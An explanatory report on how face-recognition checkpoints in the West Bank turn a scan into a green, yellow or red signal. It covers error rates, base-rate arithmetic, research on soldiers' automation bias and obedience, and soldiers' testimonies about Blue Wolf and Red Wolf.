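# Colour-coded biometric checkpoints and soldiers' decisions to detain, arrest or let pass

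## How a face scan becomes a colour on a soldier's screen

At a colour-coded biometric checkpoint, a computer identifies a person by face or identity card and shows the soldier a coloured signal. The colour, usually green, yellow or red, stands for a status or an instruction to let the person pass, hold them or arrest them. The best-documented examples are Blue Wolf, a phone application, and Red Wolf, a system at fixed checkpoints, both used by the Israeli army in the West Bank. These systems raise the questions of how far the colour changes what the soldier does and who is responsible when a wrong colour leads to a detention. No published study appears to have measured how often soldiers act against the colour, so the evidence comes from soldiers' testimony, residents' accounts, documents, and experiments and records from other settings.

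A face scan goes through a series of technical steps before a colour appears on the soldier's screen. Each step can fail in its own way, but the soldier sees only the colour.

### From camera to score

The process starts with a photograph, called the probe. Software finds the face in the picture, straightens it, and passes it to a neural network that turns it into a template, a long list of numbers. Pictures of the same person should produce more similar templates than pictures of different people. The software then compares the new template with one made earlier from a stored photograph and calculates a similarity score. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system reports a match. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, describes these steps for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of this software.

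Face recognition algorithms score the similarity of two faces on different scales. Grother ran several algorithms on two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm from the French supplier Idemia gave 6,803.72, and a 2025 algorithm from Paravision gave 0.4118. Both scores were strong matches, which fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match the same pictures. A score therefore can't be read as a match or a non-match until somebody chooses a threshold for that particular algorithm, and Grother notes that the system's owner chooses it to carry out a policy. At a checkpoint the owner is an army or a ministry, and the soldier at the gate has no say in the threshold.

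NIST's *Annex 16*, part of a 2019 study of how errors differ between groups, explains that as the threshold goes up, false matches fall towards zero and the share of people the system fails to recognise rises towards 100%. An owner who fears letting a wanted person through will set the threshold low and accept more false alarms, while one who fears long queues and wrongful arrests will set it high.

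### Does this face fit this card?

Face recognition does two jobs at checkpoints. The simpler one is one-to-one verification, in which a person presents a card and the software compares the face in front of the camera with the single photograph linked to that card.

In 2019, Israel installed face-recognition gates at crossings from the West Bank, a system the army calls Speed Gate. Palestinians need a permit to work in Israel, and the construction worker Imad Khalil had his picture taken at a military base to get one, according to Estrin's NPR radio report *Israel Uses Controversial Technology To Screen Palestinians In The West Bank*. The picture went into a biometric database. At the crossing, Khalil puts an Israeli-issued card on a sensor, looks into a small black camera, and walks through if his face matches the picture on file. He told Estrin that the crossing used to take "a good two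 hours" and that workers now pass at once.

An estimated 8,000 people a day passed through Qalandiya, the large crossing between Ramallah and Jerusalem, according to Israel Hayom's *Israel invests in high-tech upgrades at West Bank crossings* (2019). Observers in Eyewitness Blogs' *‘Have a safe and pleasant stay’* counted 27 automatic gates there, which replaced five stations where staff checked permits by hand. Israeli defence officials told NPR they would install the software at every West Bank crossing serving Palestinians within months. The separate checkpoints that Israelis drive through do not have it.

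These gates also show coloured lights, but whatever their purpose, they were not labels telling a soldier what to do. Estrin watched a green light fall on people's faces as the camera identified them. Israel Hayom describes the display glowing red as the software confirmed the permit holder's identity and opened the turnstile.

A one-to-one check can wrongly let through someone carrying another person's card (a false match) or stop the card's rightful holder (a false rejection). NIST usually compares algorithms at a threshold where one pair of strangers in a million would match. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that, at this threshold, the algorithm ranked 112th of more than 350 in March 2026 results wrongly rejected 1.08% of pairs of border photographs showing the same person. A gate with that rejection rate and Qalandiya's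 8,000 daily crossings would turn away about 86 rightful card holders a day, unless they tried again or a guard stepped in. A guard can usually settle such a case quickly by looking at the card and the person.

### Who is this?

One-to-many search is harder. The person makes no claim about identity, so the software compares the face with every template in a database, which engineers call the gallery, to find out who it is. A soldier needs this kind of search when stopping a stranger who has shown no card.

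A search can run in two modes. For an investigation, the operator asks for a fixed number of candidates, say the eight most similar faces, and a person reviews them. There is no threshold, so the search always returns somebody, even when the person in the picture is not in the database. For automatic identification, which Grother calls "lights out", the software returns only candidates above the threshold and treats the top one as the answer. A checkpoint that displays a single colour depends on the second mode. The software has already used some rule to select one record before the soldier looks at the screen, though the display may also include the stored photograph.

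The person at the checkpoint may not be in the database, in which case good software has to return nothing. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* describes the task as to "correctly identify or ignore" the people in view. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches on people absent from the database that still return someone above the threshold. The miss rate is the share of searches on people in the database that fail to return them above the threshold.

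Database size pushes the false positive rate up, and Grother gives the arithmetic. If the chance of a false match in one comparison is FMR, and the database holds N people, then

false positive rate = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

because a search is clean only if every one of the N comparisons is. When the product is small this is close to N × FMR. Grother's example is a casino that checks visitors against a book of 500 known cheats with software set to one false match in a million comparisons. Each search of an innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false alarm, and a day with 10,000 visitors brings five. Put 100,000 people in the database with the same threshold and the chance per search rises to about 9.5%. To bring it back to 1 in 2,000 the owner would need a threshold 200 times as strict, and would miss more of the people on the list.

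The reason is that a larger database contains more lookalikes. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, a 2026 paper on photo lineups, reviews earlier experiments in which the scores of the highest-ranked strangers rose as the database grew, while the scores of true matches hardly changed. Grother adds that some algorithms don't follow the formula and keep a roughly constant false positive rate as the database grows. An army would have to test its own software to know which kind it had.

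The effect of a false match depends on who is in the database. If it holds only a watchlist of people the system is meant to flag, every false match produces an alarm. If it covers the whole local population, most passers-by have their own photograph in it, which will normally score higher than any lookalike's. When a false match does occur, the system assigns the passer-by a neighbour's record, which is usually harmless but can give a wanted person a neighbour's green code.

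Some researchers doubt that a score threshold is the best test of whether a person is in the database. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) proposes checking where the top candidate's other stored photographs rank. They should also rank near the top if the person is that candidate, but they tend to scatter down the list if the candidate is a chance lookalike. The method needs several pictures of each person, which a database built from single permit photographs would not have.

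### From a record to a colour

Once the software has matched the face to an identity, the computer opens the record stored under that identity and applies a rule to convert its contents into a colour. For example, the rule could be to show red if there is an arrest order, yellow if there is no valid permit, and green otherwise. Estrin's account of Speed Gate describes the card, the camera and the walk through the gate, but gives no such rule.

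The colour may reflect things other than how dangerous someone is, though people often call it a risk class. It may reflect an arrest order, which means that some authority wants the person in custody, perhaps for something that happened years ago. It may also reflect a missing permit, which is a matter of paperwork. At Qalandiya, according to the Israeli monitoring group MachsomWatch, people with Palestinian Authority identity cards cannot pass towards Jerusalem without a special permit, so a refusal there need not imply suspicion. A security agency's restriction is closer to a judgement of risk, but the soldier may not have access to the reasons for it. A colour may also mean only that the search found no record, because the person is new to the area or because a bad camera angle made the software miss a stored photograph.

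A soldier might reasonably arrest someone when there is a valid order, turn back someone without a permit, and only ask for a card when the search finds no match. If the rule gives two or more of these cases the same colour, the soldier cannot tell them apart without opening the record or calling somebody. The colour also leaves out the similarity score, so a match that barely cleared the threshold looks the same on the screen as one that cleared it by a wide margin.

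### What current tests show about error rates

Face recognition has improved so much that old failure rates are a poor guide to current software. In 2026 Grother placed a 2004 portrait of himself in a database with 12 million other people and used ten algorithms to search for it with earlier and later pictures. Searches succeeded with a face in shadow and even with one turned 90 degrees from the camera, but failed with a few pictures. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that it came first in NIST's August 2026 search of 12 million police photographs and made over 40% fewer errors on border photographs than its own 2025 entry. NIST ran the test, but the company is describing its own results.

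According to Grother, a search will succeed every time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, and the image is of good enough quality and has not been manipulated. Checkpoints can fail to meet several of these conditions. A strict definition of a good image allows the head to turn only about 5 degrees to the side or up and down. A worker who stops and stares into a fixed camera can come close to that, although many cameras do not adjust for a person's height, according to NIST's 2019 annex. A soldier photographing someone in the street with a phone has less control over the angle of the person's head.

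Video tests clearly show the effect of the setting. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compared the best algorithm of 2015 with the best of 2024 on the same footage of people in motion.

| Setting | People in database | False positives allowed | Missed, best of 2015 | Missed, best of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-boarding gate, one webcam | 48,000 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
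| Luggage area, two webcams | 4,800 | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Public space, mixed cameras | 4,800 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Television footage | 935 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

Of these tests, the boarding gate most resembles a checkpoint turnstile, and its result is very good, even with a large database and a strict limit on false positives. The test used 250 actors, so the true miss rate could still be about 1%. Television footage gave by far the worst result, even though the database held only 935 people, because the faces often point away from the camera and the stored pictures are also uncontrolled. In these tests, image quality affected the miss rate more than database size did. In a separate set of long-range videos, the algorithms could still recognise people at 300 metres, but accuracy fell sharply from 650 metres on.

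Poor images mostly cause misses, but they can also cause false matches. Grother shows a face of only 32 by 24 pixels scoring high against a stranger, and an algorithm that makes more errors of both kinds as the head turns away. Misses also become more common as the stored picture ages, above all for young people. In a test, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI failed to recognise 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men from pictures taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. A checkpoint that photographs teenagers and keeps the pictures will therefore fail to recognise some of them years later.

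The same threshold can also produce very different false match rates for different groups. With a 2023 algorithm from the company Innovatrics, Grother found about 1 false match in 16,000 comparisons among Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 among Kenyan women aged 20 or younger, and 1 in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. The comparison by country of birth includes Iraq and Iran but has no Palestinian group, so it provides no false match rate for a West Bank gate. The 2026 rankings don't provide one either, because they apply only to particular versions of particular algorithms, and a gate from 2019 benefits from later progress only if its owner has replaced the software.

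### Wrong person or wrong record

A false red can come from a false match or a record error. In a false match, the system links the face to somebody else's record. In a record error, the system identifies the person correctly but the record is wrong, for example because a court has cancelled the order, nobody has entered a permit granted yesterday, or a clerk filed one person's arrest under another's number. Record errors turn up even in the databases that NIST uses for testing. In its collection of 12 million police photographs, some pairs labelled as different people score as if they were the same person, and Grother says one cause is that the same person was filed under two identities.

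A soldier at the gate has a fair chance of catching a false match if the screen shows more than a colour. The simplest check is to ask for the identity card and compare its name and number with the record. Comparing the face with the stored photograph is harder than it seems, partly because a false match shows someone who looks similar. Grother rates current software far above people at judging unfamiliar faces, especially when the people are tired, untrained, short of time or looking at members of a group they do not know well. People may still do better than the software at ruling a match out, for example when they spot a small mark that appears in only one of the images.

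When the record itself is wrong, the face still fits the photograph, the card fits the name, and every check the soldier can make on the spot confirms the red. The only sign of the error may be the traveller's protest, which a guilty person could also make, or a paper the traveller happens to be carrying. To settle the question, someone has to contact the office that keeps the record. Better cameras and algorithms do not prevent this kind of mistake, and may make it more convincing, because the identification is correct.

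### How often is a red right?

Even a small error rate can make most alarms false when few of the people passing through a checkpoint are wanted. The share who are wanted is called the base rate. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose that 2,000 people cross in a day and the army wants one of them. The system catches 95% of wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The expected number of true reds is 0.95 a day. The other 1,999 people produce 1,999 × 0.001, or about 2, false reds. Of roughly three reds a day, then, about two are false, and the chance that a given red is right is

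0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 2.0) = about 32%.

Over 100 such days, the soldiers would see about 95 true reds and 200 false ones, and would miss 5 wanted people. The absence of a red is far more reliable, because only about 1 in 40,000 unflagged people would be wanted.

Catching a larger share of wanted people barely changes how often a red is right. In July 2024 an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed only 0.15% of people at the same false positive rate of 0.1%, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). With that catch rate instead of 95%, a red in the example is right 33% of the time. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, raises the figure to about 83%. At the original 0.1%, having ten wanted people among the 2,000 also gives about 83%, while having one in 20,000 crossings gives less than 5%. A red from the same software can therefore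 deserve much more trust at one gate than at another, depending on what share of the people crossing are wanted.

Errors in the records add more false reds. If two of the other 1,999 people each have an old arrest order that a court has cancelled but nobody has deleted, the system will usually flag them too, and only about 20% of reds will be correct. Even a perfect matcher, one that never confused two faces or missed anyone, would still produce three reds a day, only one of them correct. The soldier would see the same colour for all three, with the correct name under each.

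## Why an operator might follow a machine's label

In the invented example of a gate with 2,000 crossings a day, a soldier who arrests everyone shown as red will arrest about two innocent people for every wanted one. How many innocent people are actually detained depends on what the soldier does before acting on the colour. The best-known explanation for acting on a wrong signal is automation bias. But a soldier might also follow a red because the system is usually right, because red is an order, or because letting the person go could bring punishment. An onlooker couldn't tell these reasons apart, since in each case the screen turns red and the soldier makes the arrest.

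### Automation bias

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants, instead of checking for oneself. The term comes from Mosier and colleagues' study of pilots in a simulated flight, according to the review *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009). In later experiments, researchers told students that an automated aid sometimes failed and that the other instruments never did. Many students still followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it.

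Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a wrong machine signal, such as detaining somebody because of a false red. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no signal, such as letting a wanted person pass because the camera missed them, despite other grounds for stopping them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) applies both terms to military decision aids and contrasts them with algorithm aversion, the rejection of machine advice in favour of one's own judgement. Its example of aversion is the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

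Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain automation bias through attention. They reviewed research on the bias together with work on complacency, the failure to monitor a machine closely enough. Others had mostly treated the two as separate problems. Complacency appears when an operator has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the machine for attention. A soldier at a gate may be watching a crowd and listening to a radio as well as reading a screen. Comparing two faces takes longer than reading a colour, so a busy soldier will probably drop the comparison first.

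The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people may follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of an error or trust the machine's judgement over their own. The size of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions, so a figure measured in a cockpit or a hospital may not hold at a checkpoint.

Alberdi and colleagues object to words like "complacency" and "over-reliance", which put the fault on the operator and cover several different processes. Some operators know that the machine makes mistakes but depend on it anyway, to save effort for other work. When Alberdi and colleagues studied software that marks suspicious areas in breast X-rays, they found automation bias even among readers who said they mistrusted the software. They describe three routes to an omission error, all of which could occur at a gate. A soldier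 may stop looking for other signs once the screen shows green. The soldier may take green as evidence that a person is harmless, when it may mean only that the search found nothing. Or the soldier may demand stronger grounds for questioning someone marked green than they would at a gate with no screen. False reds can also do harm even when soldiers don't trust the machine too much, because checking them takes time and attention away from everyone else in the queue.

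### Complying with red and relying on green

Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting when the warning appears, and reliance is refraining from action when it does not. A soldier who detains on red is complying, and one who lets people pass on green without further checks is relying. Alberdi and colleagues point out that too much compliance leads to commission errors and too much reliance to omission errors. Yellow fits this scheme only if soldiers know what to do when they see it. If it means "hold and call", a soldier complies by holding the person and making the call.

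In Meyer's analysis, compliance should depend on how often a red is right, and reliance on how often a green is right. These rates can differ widely at the same gate. In the invented example, only 32% of reds are right, while about 1 in 40,000 unflagged people is wanted. A soldier who understood those figures would be sceptical of the reds and rarely worry about the greens.

People don't keep reliance and compliance as separate as the theory requires. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, gave students red "threat" and green "no threat" cues, and found that the accuracy of the greens did not affect compliance with the reds. But when a quarter of the reds were false, the students stopped relying on the greens as well. Soldiers who reacted in the same way to frequent false reds would start checking people marked green, which would slow the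 queue.

### What a second look is worth

Bayes' theorem shows how much a soldier's own check adds to a red. It is easiest to use with odds, the number of true cases for each false one. The gate in the example produces 0.95 true reds and about 2 false ones a day, which makes the odds 0.475. The rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds that the red label is correct are called the prior odds before the soldier checks it and the posterior odds afterwards. When the check confirms the label, the likelihood ratio is the share of true matches that pass the check divided by the share of false matches that pass it.

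Suppose the soldier ignores the colour and compares the traveller's face with the stored photograph, accepting 90% of true matches and 20% of false ones (again, invented figures). The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 20 = 4.5. If the soldier accepts the match, the odds rise to 0.475 × 4.5 = 2.14, and the chance that the red label is correct rises from 32% to about 68%.

Now suppose that the colour sways the comparison. Having seen red, the soldier expects the faces to match and accepts 95% of true matches and 60% of false ones. The ratio falls to 1.58, the odds reach only 0.75, and the chance that the red is right is about 43%. Over 100 days, with 95 true reds and 200 false ones, the two soldiers would produce these results:

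| | Independent check | Check swayed by the colour |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted people detained | about 86 | about 90 |
| Innocent people detained | 40 | 120 |
| Chance that a detained person is wanted | 68% | 43% |

The swayed soldier catches about five more wanted people and detains 80 more innocent ones. When either soldier rejects a match, the chance that the person is wanted drops to about 6%, so the swayed soldier's rejections are just as informative, though much rarer.

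Researchers could measure this effect using the method in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology. The method counts the cases in which wrong machine output overturns a correct first judgement. At a checkpoint, soldiers would compare the faces and write down an answer before seeing the colour, then decide again afterwards. Comparing the two answers would directly reveal a rise from 20% to 60% in the share of false matches accepted.

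Even an independent face check cannot catch a record error, such as a cancelled arrest order still listed as active, because the traveller is the person in the photograph. The soldier will accept the face match for 90% of people with cancelled orders, the same rate as for people with valid ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the check does not change the odds that the order is valid.

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) notes that users of advanced alert systems sometimes have to make a decision with no independent way to evaluate the system's output. A soldier is in much the same position when the record is wrong. Calling the office that keeps the record helps only if the office checks whether the order is still valid, rather than reading out the same entry.

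A soldier who saw the similarity score as well as the colour would start with a better estimate of how likely a red is to be right. Suppose that 100 of the 295 reds have very high similarity scores and that 90 of those are right, while only 5 of the other 195 are. With the scores, the soldier could treat the first group as 90% reliable and the second as less than 3% reliable, instead of treating every red as 32% reliable. It would also help to know the reason for the red and the age of the record, because an old order has had more time to lapse.

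### Other reasons to follow a red

Following a machine is not a bias if the machine deserves it. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, set out the rational rule for acting on a warning, which depends on the odds and on the costs of the two possible mistakes. For a checkpoint, their formula amounts to detaining someone when

odds that the person is wanted > cost of detaining an innocent person ÷ cost of releasing a wanted one

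With odds of 0.475 that a person labelled red is wanted, detention makes sense if releasing a wanted person is more than about 2.1 times as bad as detaining an innocent one. A soldier could therefore know that two in three red labels are false and still reasonably hold everyone who gets one, particularly if holding means a ten-minute wait while somebody makes a call, though a night in a cell would need much stronger justification.

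If soldiers trust red labels rationally, their trust should rise and fall with how often the labels are right. One test is to change that rate and let the soldiers learn it. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, found that students adjusted only partly and went on responding to warnings that carried no valid information, which reliability can't explain. A count of errors is much weaker evidence of bias, because somebody who sensibly stops checking a nearly perfect system will also miss its rare mistakes. This applies to a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, in which people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy. To show bias, a researcher has to show that people did worse than they would have if they had weighed all the available information properly.

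Soldiers may also follow a label because they have been ordered to, whether or not they believe it. Kahn and colleagues treat over-reliance as human error unless standard procedures require operators to carry out the machine's recommendations without critical thought. Aviation has a roughly similar rule. According to Alberdi and colleagues, pilots must treat every message from their collision-avoidance system as a genuine alert that needs an immediate response. Like a pilot who complies with that rule, a soldier who arrests on red under orders is following the rules.

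Researchers can distinguish obedience from automation bias by asking soldiers in confidence whether they think the person in front of them is wanted. Soldiers with automation bias will tend to say yes, while obedient soldiers may say no and make the arrest anyway. Obedient soldiers can also be expected to act the same way if the instruction comes from a paper list or an officer on the radio, and to start releasing people once a commander allows it.

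Self-protection changes how a soldier weighs the two possible errors in Douer and Meyer's rule. If a soldier overrides a red and the person later attacks someone, investigators may trace the release to that soldier, but detaining an innocent person for an afternoon may have no consequences for the soldier. If a wrongful release would be 20 times as bad for the soldier as a wrongful detention, the rule favours detention whenever the odds that the red is correct exceed 0.05. Those odds are still about 0.06 after an independent face check has rejected the match, so this soldier will detain the person despite correctly believing that the red is about 94% likely to be wrong.

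An operator may also follow a label because it gives them somebody else to blame for a mistake. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines this among bail judges in Kentucky, who already had access to a computer's prediction of whether a defendant would be rearrested or miss court. In June 2011 a new policy added a recommendation not to require money bail when the predicted risk was low or moderate. Lenient decisions then increased by 30–40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk. The way the system calculated risk had not changed, so the increase suggests that the recommendation worked at least partly by reducing the blame judges would face for a visible mistake.

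The policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which some had not been doing, and Albright adjusted the estimate for that. The result fits the blame explanation well, though judges may also have been deferring to the new policy. A checkpoint study could separate the two explanations. With the same facts behind both labels, one group of soldiers would see "arrest order on file" and another would see "arrest". More detentions under the second wording would suggest that something other than belief in the record was influencing the soldiers. The researchers could then keep that wording and promise soldiers that nobody would punish a release made in good faith. If detentions fell, fear of blame had been part of the reason. Self-protection can also make soldiers follow green labels, since a soldier who lets a wanted person through on a green can cite the screen as the reason.

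A low override rate would not show why soldiers follow the label. Douer and Meyer measure the operator's contribution as the share of the uncertainty about the operator's action that remains once the machine's output is known. This share is zero when the output completely determines the action, so a checkpoint where every red led to an arrest and every green to a pass would score zero whether the soldiers acted out of bias, reasonable trust, obedience or fear.

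### When soldiers might ignore the reds

Research on alarms also supports the opposite prediction, that people who see many false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. It should be a particular risk at gates like the one in the example, where most red labels are false.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, describe two ways of coping with unreliable alarms. One is to respond to all of them or none, depending on whether they seem reliable enough to act on. The other, probability matching, is to respond about as often as the alarms are right. A soldier who did this at the example gate would detain on about a third of the reds and, without further information, would pick them more or less at random. Over 100 days that would catch about 30 of the 95 wanted people who showed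 red and detain about 64 innocent people.

People who can check an alarm have an option besides following or ignoring it. In the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, most participants ignored a substantial number of alarms when half or fewer were true and they could not check them. They ignored far fewer when they could check whether an alarm was valid, although the workload from other tasks also affected the result. Soldiers at a checkpoint can check for false matches but not for record errors.

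Evidence from real work also counts against the simple cry-wolf prediction that frequent false alarms make people slower or less likely to respond to true ones. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 497 alerts warning controllers that aircraft might come too close together. Although 47% were false, facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or delayed responses to true ones. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared, so they evidently had other information about the danger, whereas a soldier meeting a stranger has much less.

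Soldiers also have to find out that red labels were false before they can learn to doubt them. Wiczorek and colleagues told their students after every trial whether the answer had been right. But a soldier who hands a detainee over to another unit may never hear the outcome, and may count a wrongful arrest as a success. Even soldiers who do find out may go on detaining people if their orders require it or if they would take the blame for a release.

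## What Israeli soldiers say the colours told them to do

Israeli soldiers who have described these systems in public talk mostly about what the colours meant, the instructions that went with them, whom they had to call and how many photographs their officers wanted. A few also describe what they did after seeing a colour. They say little about whether they trusted the colours, so we can't tell from their accounts whether a soldier who arrests someone when the screen shows red acts from automation bias, reasonable trust, obedience or fear of blame.

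### The four Wolf systems

Wolf Pack is the army's main database of Palestinians in the West Bank. A former soldier who knew it first-hand told The Washington Post in November 2021 that it held profiles of virtually every Palestinian there, with photographs, family histories, education and a security rating. Soldiers could open it only on desktop computers in secure places. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) adds that the profiles include permits, licence plates and whether the person is wanted by the authorities. The Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, shares control of the information and decides, among other things, whom to arrest.

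Blue Wolf is an army smartphone app that searches a smaller version of Wolf Pack when a soldier photographs someone's face or scans a card. Haaretz's *Israeli soldiers not allowed off shifts until they enter 50 Palestinian names* (March 2022) lists some of the contents of the app's database: identity number, age, gender, residence, vehicle licence plates, contacts with other people and permission to work in Israel.

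Red Wolf works at fixed checkpoints, where cameras photograph people as they approach a turnstile. Witnesses in Hebron told Amnesty that they first came across it in 2022, but soldiers' accounts from 2020 mention it by name. The Post also described checkpoint cameras in Hebron that identified Palestinians before they showed a card, but it did not name the system.

Guards at Israeli settlements use a phone app called White Wolf to scan a Palestinian's identity card before letting the person in, for example to work on a building site. According to the Post, settlers have no power to detain anyone, so a guard who gets a bad result can only refuse entry and call the army or the police.

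### The soldiers behind the accounts

Most of the detail comes from four anonymous testimonies published by Breaking the Silence, an organisation of Israeli army veterans that opposes the occupation. One speaker, here called the checkpoint soldier, operated Red Wolf. Amnesty dates the soldier's testimony to 2020. The New Israel Fund, which gives grants to Breaking the Silence, published its own translation in 2023 and described the speaker as a reservist.

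The patrol soldier, who told Breaking the Silence about using Blue Wolf on foot, served in Hebron in 2020, according to the notes in *Algorithmic State Violence* (Goodfriend, 2023), an anthropologist's study of surveillance in the city. A first sergeant in the 50th Battalion of the Nahal infantry brigade, whose testimony Breaking the Silence also dates to 2020, used the same app to collect photographs in Hebron. The fourth speaker, a lieutenant, served in 2021 in the Civil Administration, the military body that handles Palestinians' permits, and told Breaking the Silence about both the apps and the telephone calls that came before them.

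The press reports add fewer independent witnesses than they seem to. The Post interviewed two former soldiers and read accounts that those two and four others had given to Breaking the Silence. *Israel using facial recognition surveillance in Palestinian city*, a November 2021 report by the news agency AFP in the Express Tribune, relies on the group's advocacy director, Ori Givati, who was also summarising testimony from six soldiers. They are probably the same six, and some of the four published testimonies may come from them too. The public information about the colours could therefore come from fewer than ten people.

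Breaking the Silence has an interest in making the army look bad, and soldiers who regret their service are more likely to approach it. The group says it has taken testimony from more than 1,400 soldiers and that it cross-checks the facts with other eyewitnesses or the archives of human rights organisations. The soldiers told the Post they wanted anonymity because they feared social and professional repercussions, but anonymity also prevents outsiders from questioning them.

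Some of the evidence doesn't depend on trust in the group. The Post cites five soldiers and a screenshot of Blue Wolf, which it obtained, for the meaning of the colours. In June 2021 the army published an online recruitment brochure for "a new platoon" that would "turn you into a Blue Wolf". The brochure promised smart cameras and alerts about the movement of wanted people. Parts of the testimonies are also more believable because they don't help the group's case against the army. The checkpoint soldier says that no red ever came up, and the lieutenant describes the app as an improvement on what it replaced.

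The army has neither confirmed nor denied what the soldiers say about the colours. It told the Post that it carries out "routine security operations" to fight terrorism and improve Palestinians' quality of life, and that it could not comment on operational capabilities. Haaretz received much the same answer. Amnesty wrote to the Israeli state on 19 April 2023 asking for a response and had received none when it published its report.

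### What each colour meant

Nearly all the accounts agree about red and green, but they differ over yellow and over people who are not in the database.

| Account | System | Green | Yellow | Red | Person not in the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the Silence, checkpoint soldier | Red Wolf | Do a security check, then let pass | "Unidentified": call the liaison office | Lock the turnstile and have the person picked up | Apparently yellow |
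| Breaking the Silence, patrol soldier | Blue Wolf | Not described | "Kind of to detain" | Arrest | Not described |
| The Washington Post | Blue Wolf | Let pass | Detain | Arrest immediately | Not described |
| The Express Tribune (AFP) | Blue Wolf | Let go | Detain and consult a superior | Arrest | No result: collect more data |
| Goodfriend | Blue Wolf | Let go | Delay | Detain | Not described |

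The main disagreement may reflect a difference between the two systems. At a Red Wolf checkpoint, yellow seems to cover people the computer cannot identify. By Givati's account, Blue Wolf gives no result for such people and shows yellow for those it has identified and flagged. Goodfriend's reading of red as "detained" is harder to explain. The source note for that passage leads to the lieutenant's testimony, which mentions restrictions and permits but no colours, so the difference may come from loose wording.

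The soldiers' vagueness could also explain some of the variation. The checkpoint soldier describes yellow as "unidentified, unknown, something like that", and the patrol soldier says that Blue Wolf was still "very beta" and didn't work well. Explanations of the app's purpose in the patrol soldier's unit were also vague. Soldiers who had been clearly briefed on the colours would probably have described them more precisely.

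How a soldier should treat someone marked yellow depends on what the colour means. A failed search is no reason for suspicion, but a flag may reflect a security agency's restriction. A soldier who learned on patrol that yellow means "detain", then moved to a checkpoint where it means "unidentified", might detain people because nobody had photographed them before. The testimonies include no reports of such a mix-up.

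Amnesty International says that when people are not already in Red Wolf, the system records their faces and they cannot pass. The checkpoint soldier says instead that the liaison office decides whether they can pass. Both accounts could be true if the office usually refuses, but the soldier never describes an actual call to the office.

Under either meaning of yellow, someone other than the soldier makes the decision. At the checkpoint, the soldier calls the District Coordination and Liaison office, a regional branch of the Civil Administration, whose staff "tell you what to do". On patrol, the soldier holds the person and asks a superior. The colour prompts the soldier to ask, but the soldier then follows a human's instruction. Any automation bias in the final decision would have to come from the office, whose staff may be reading the same record on a more detailed screen, so a study that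 observed only the soldier would miss it.

Blue Wolf also appears to give instructions without reasons. The patrol soldier mentions a pop-up to arrest somebody, and options to detain, arrest, release or check. This wording is closer to "arrest" than to "arrest order on file", so it could help a soldier shift the blame for a mistake. The lieutenant says Blue Wolf also shows whether a person has restrictions or permits, so a soldier can probably tell a missing permit from a restriction. White Wolf shows whether a restriction comes from the Shin Bet, the police or the army's Operations Branch, but not the reason for it, so a guard can't judge whether it is still justified.

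### What happened when a colour appeared

The four testimonies describe only one arrest after a red. The patrol soldier's unit "kind of arrested" a man in Hebron, took him to the base and released him after two hours.

The soldiers at first followed the label and took the man in. The speaker does not say who decided to release him or why. The order may have been out of date, an officer may have questioned him and been satisfied, or the authorities may only have wanted to know where he was. The release would count as an override only if the soldiers themselves decided to go against the label. If a superior or another agency cleared him, they were following orders both times. Either way, the man lost two hours, and the speaker does not say whether the soldiers ever learned if the red label was correct.

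At the Red Wolf checkpoint, if the system showed red, the soldier was supposed to lock the whole turnstile and call for someone to collect the wanted person. When Breaking the Silence asked whether this happened often, the soldier said it "never happened", because Palestinians who know they are wanted use openings elsewhere.

If that explanation is right, a future red at that checkpoint is less likely to be correct, because when wanted people stay away, a smaller share of those who pass through are wanted. Correct reds there would most likely come from people who don't know that the army wants them.

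The lack of reds also suggests that false reds were rare, though the soldier doesn't say how many people crossed. At one false red per 1,000 crossings, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 crossings would be about 5%. But this is weak evidence about the accuracy of the face recognition, because the soldier often typed in the identity card number, and the colour then didn't depend on a face match. Also, with a database that covers the whole population, most false matches would show as green.

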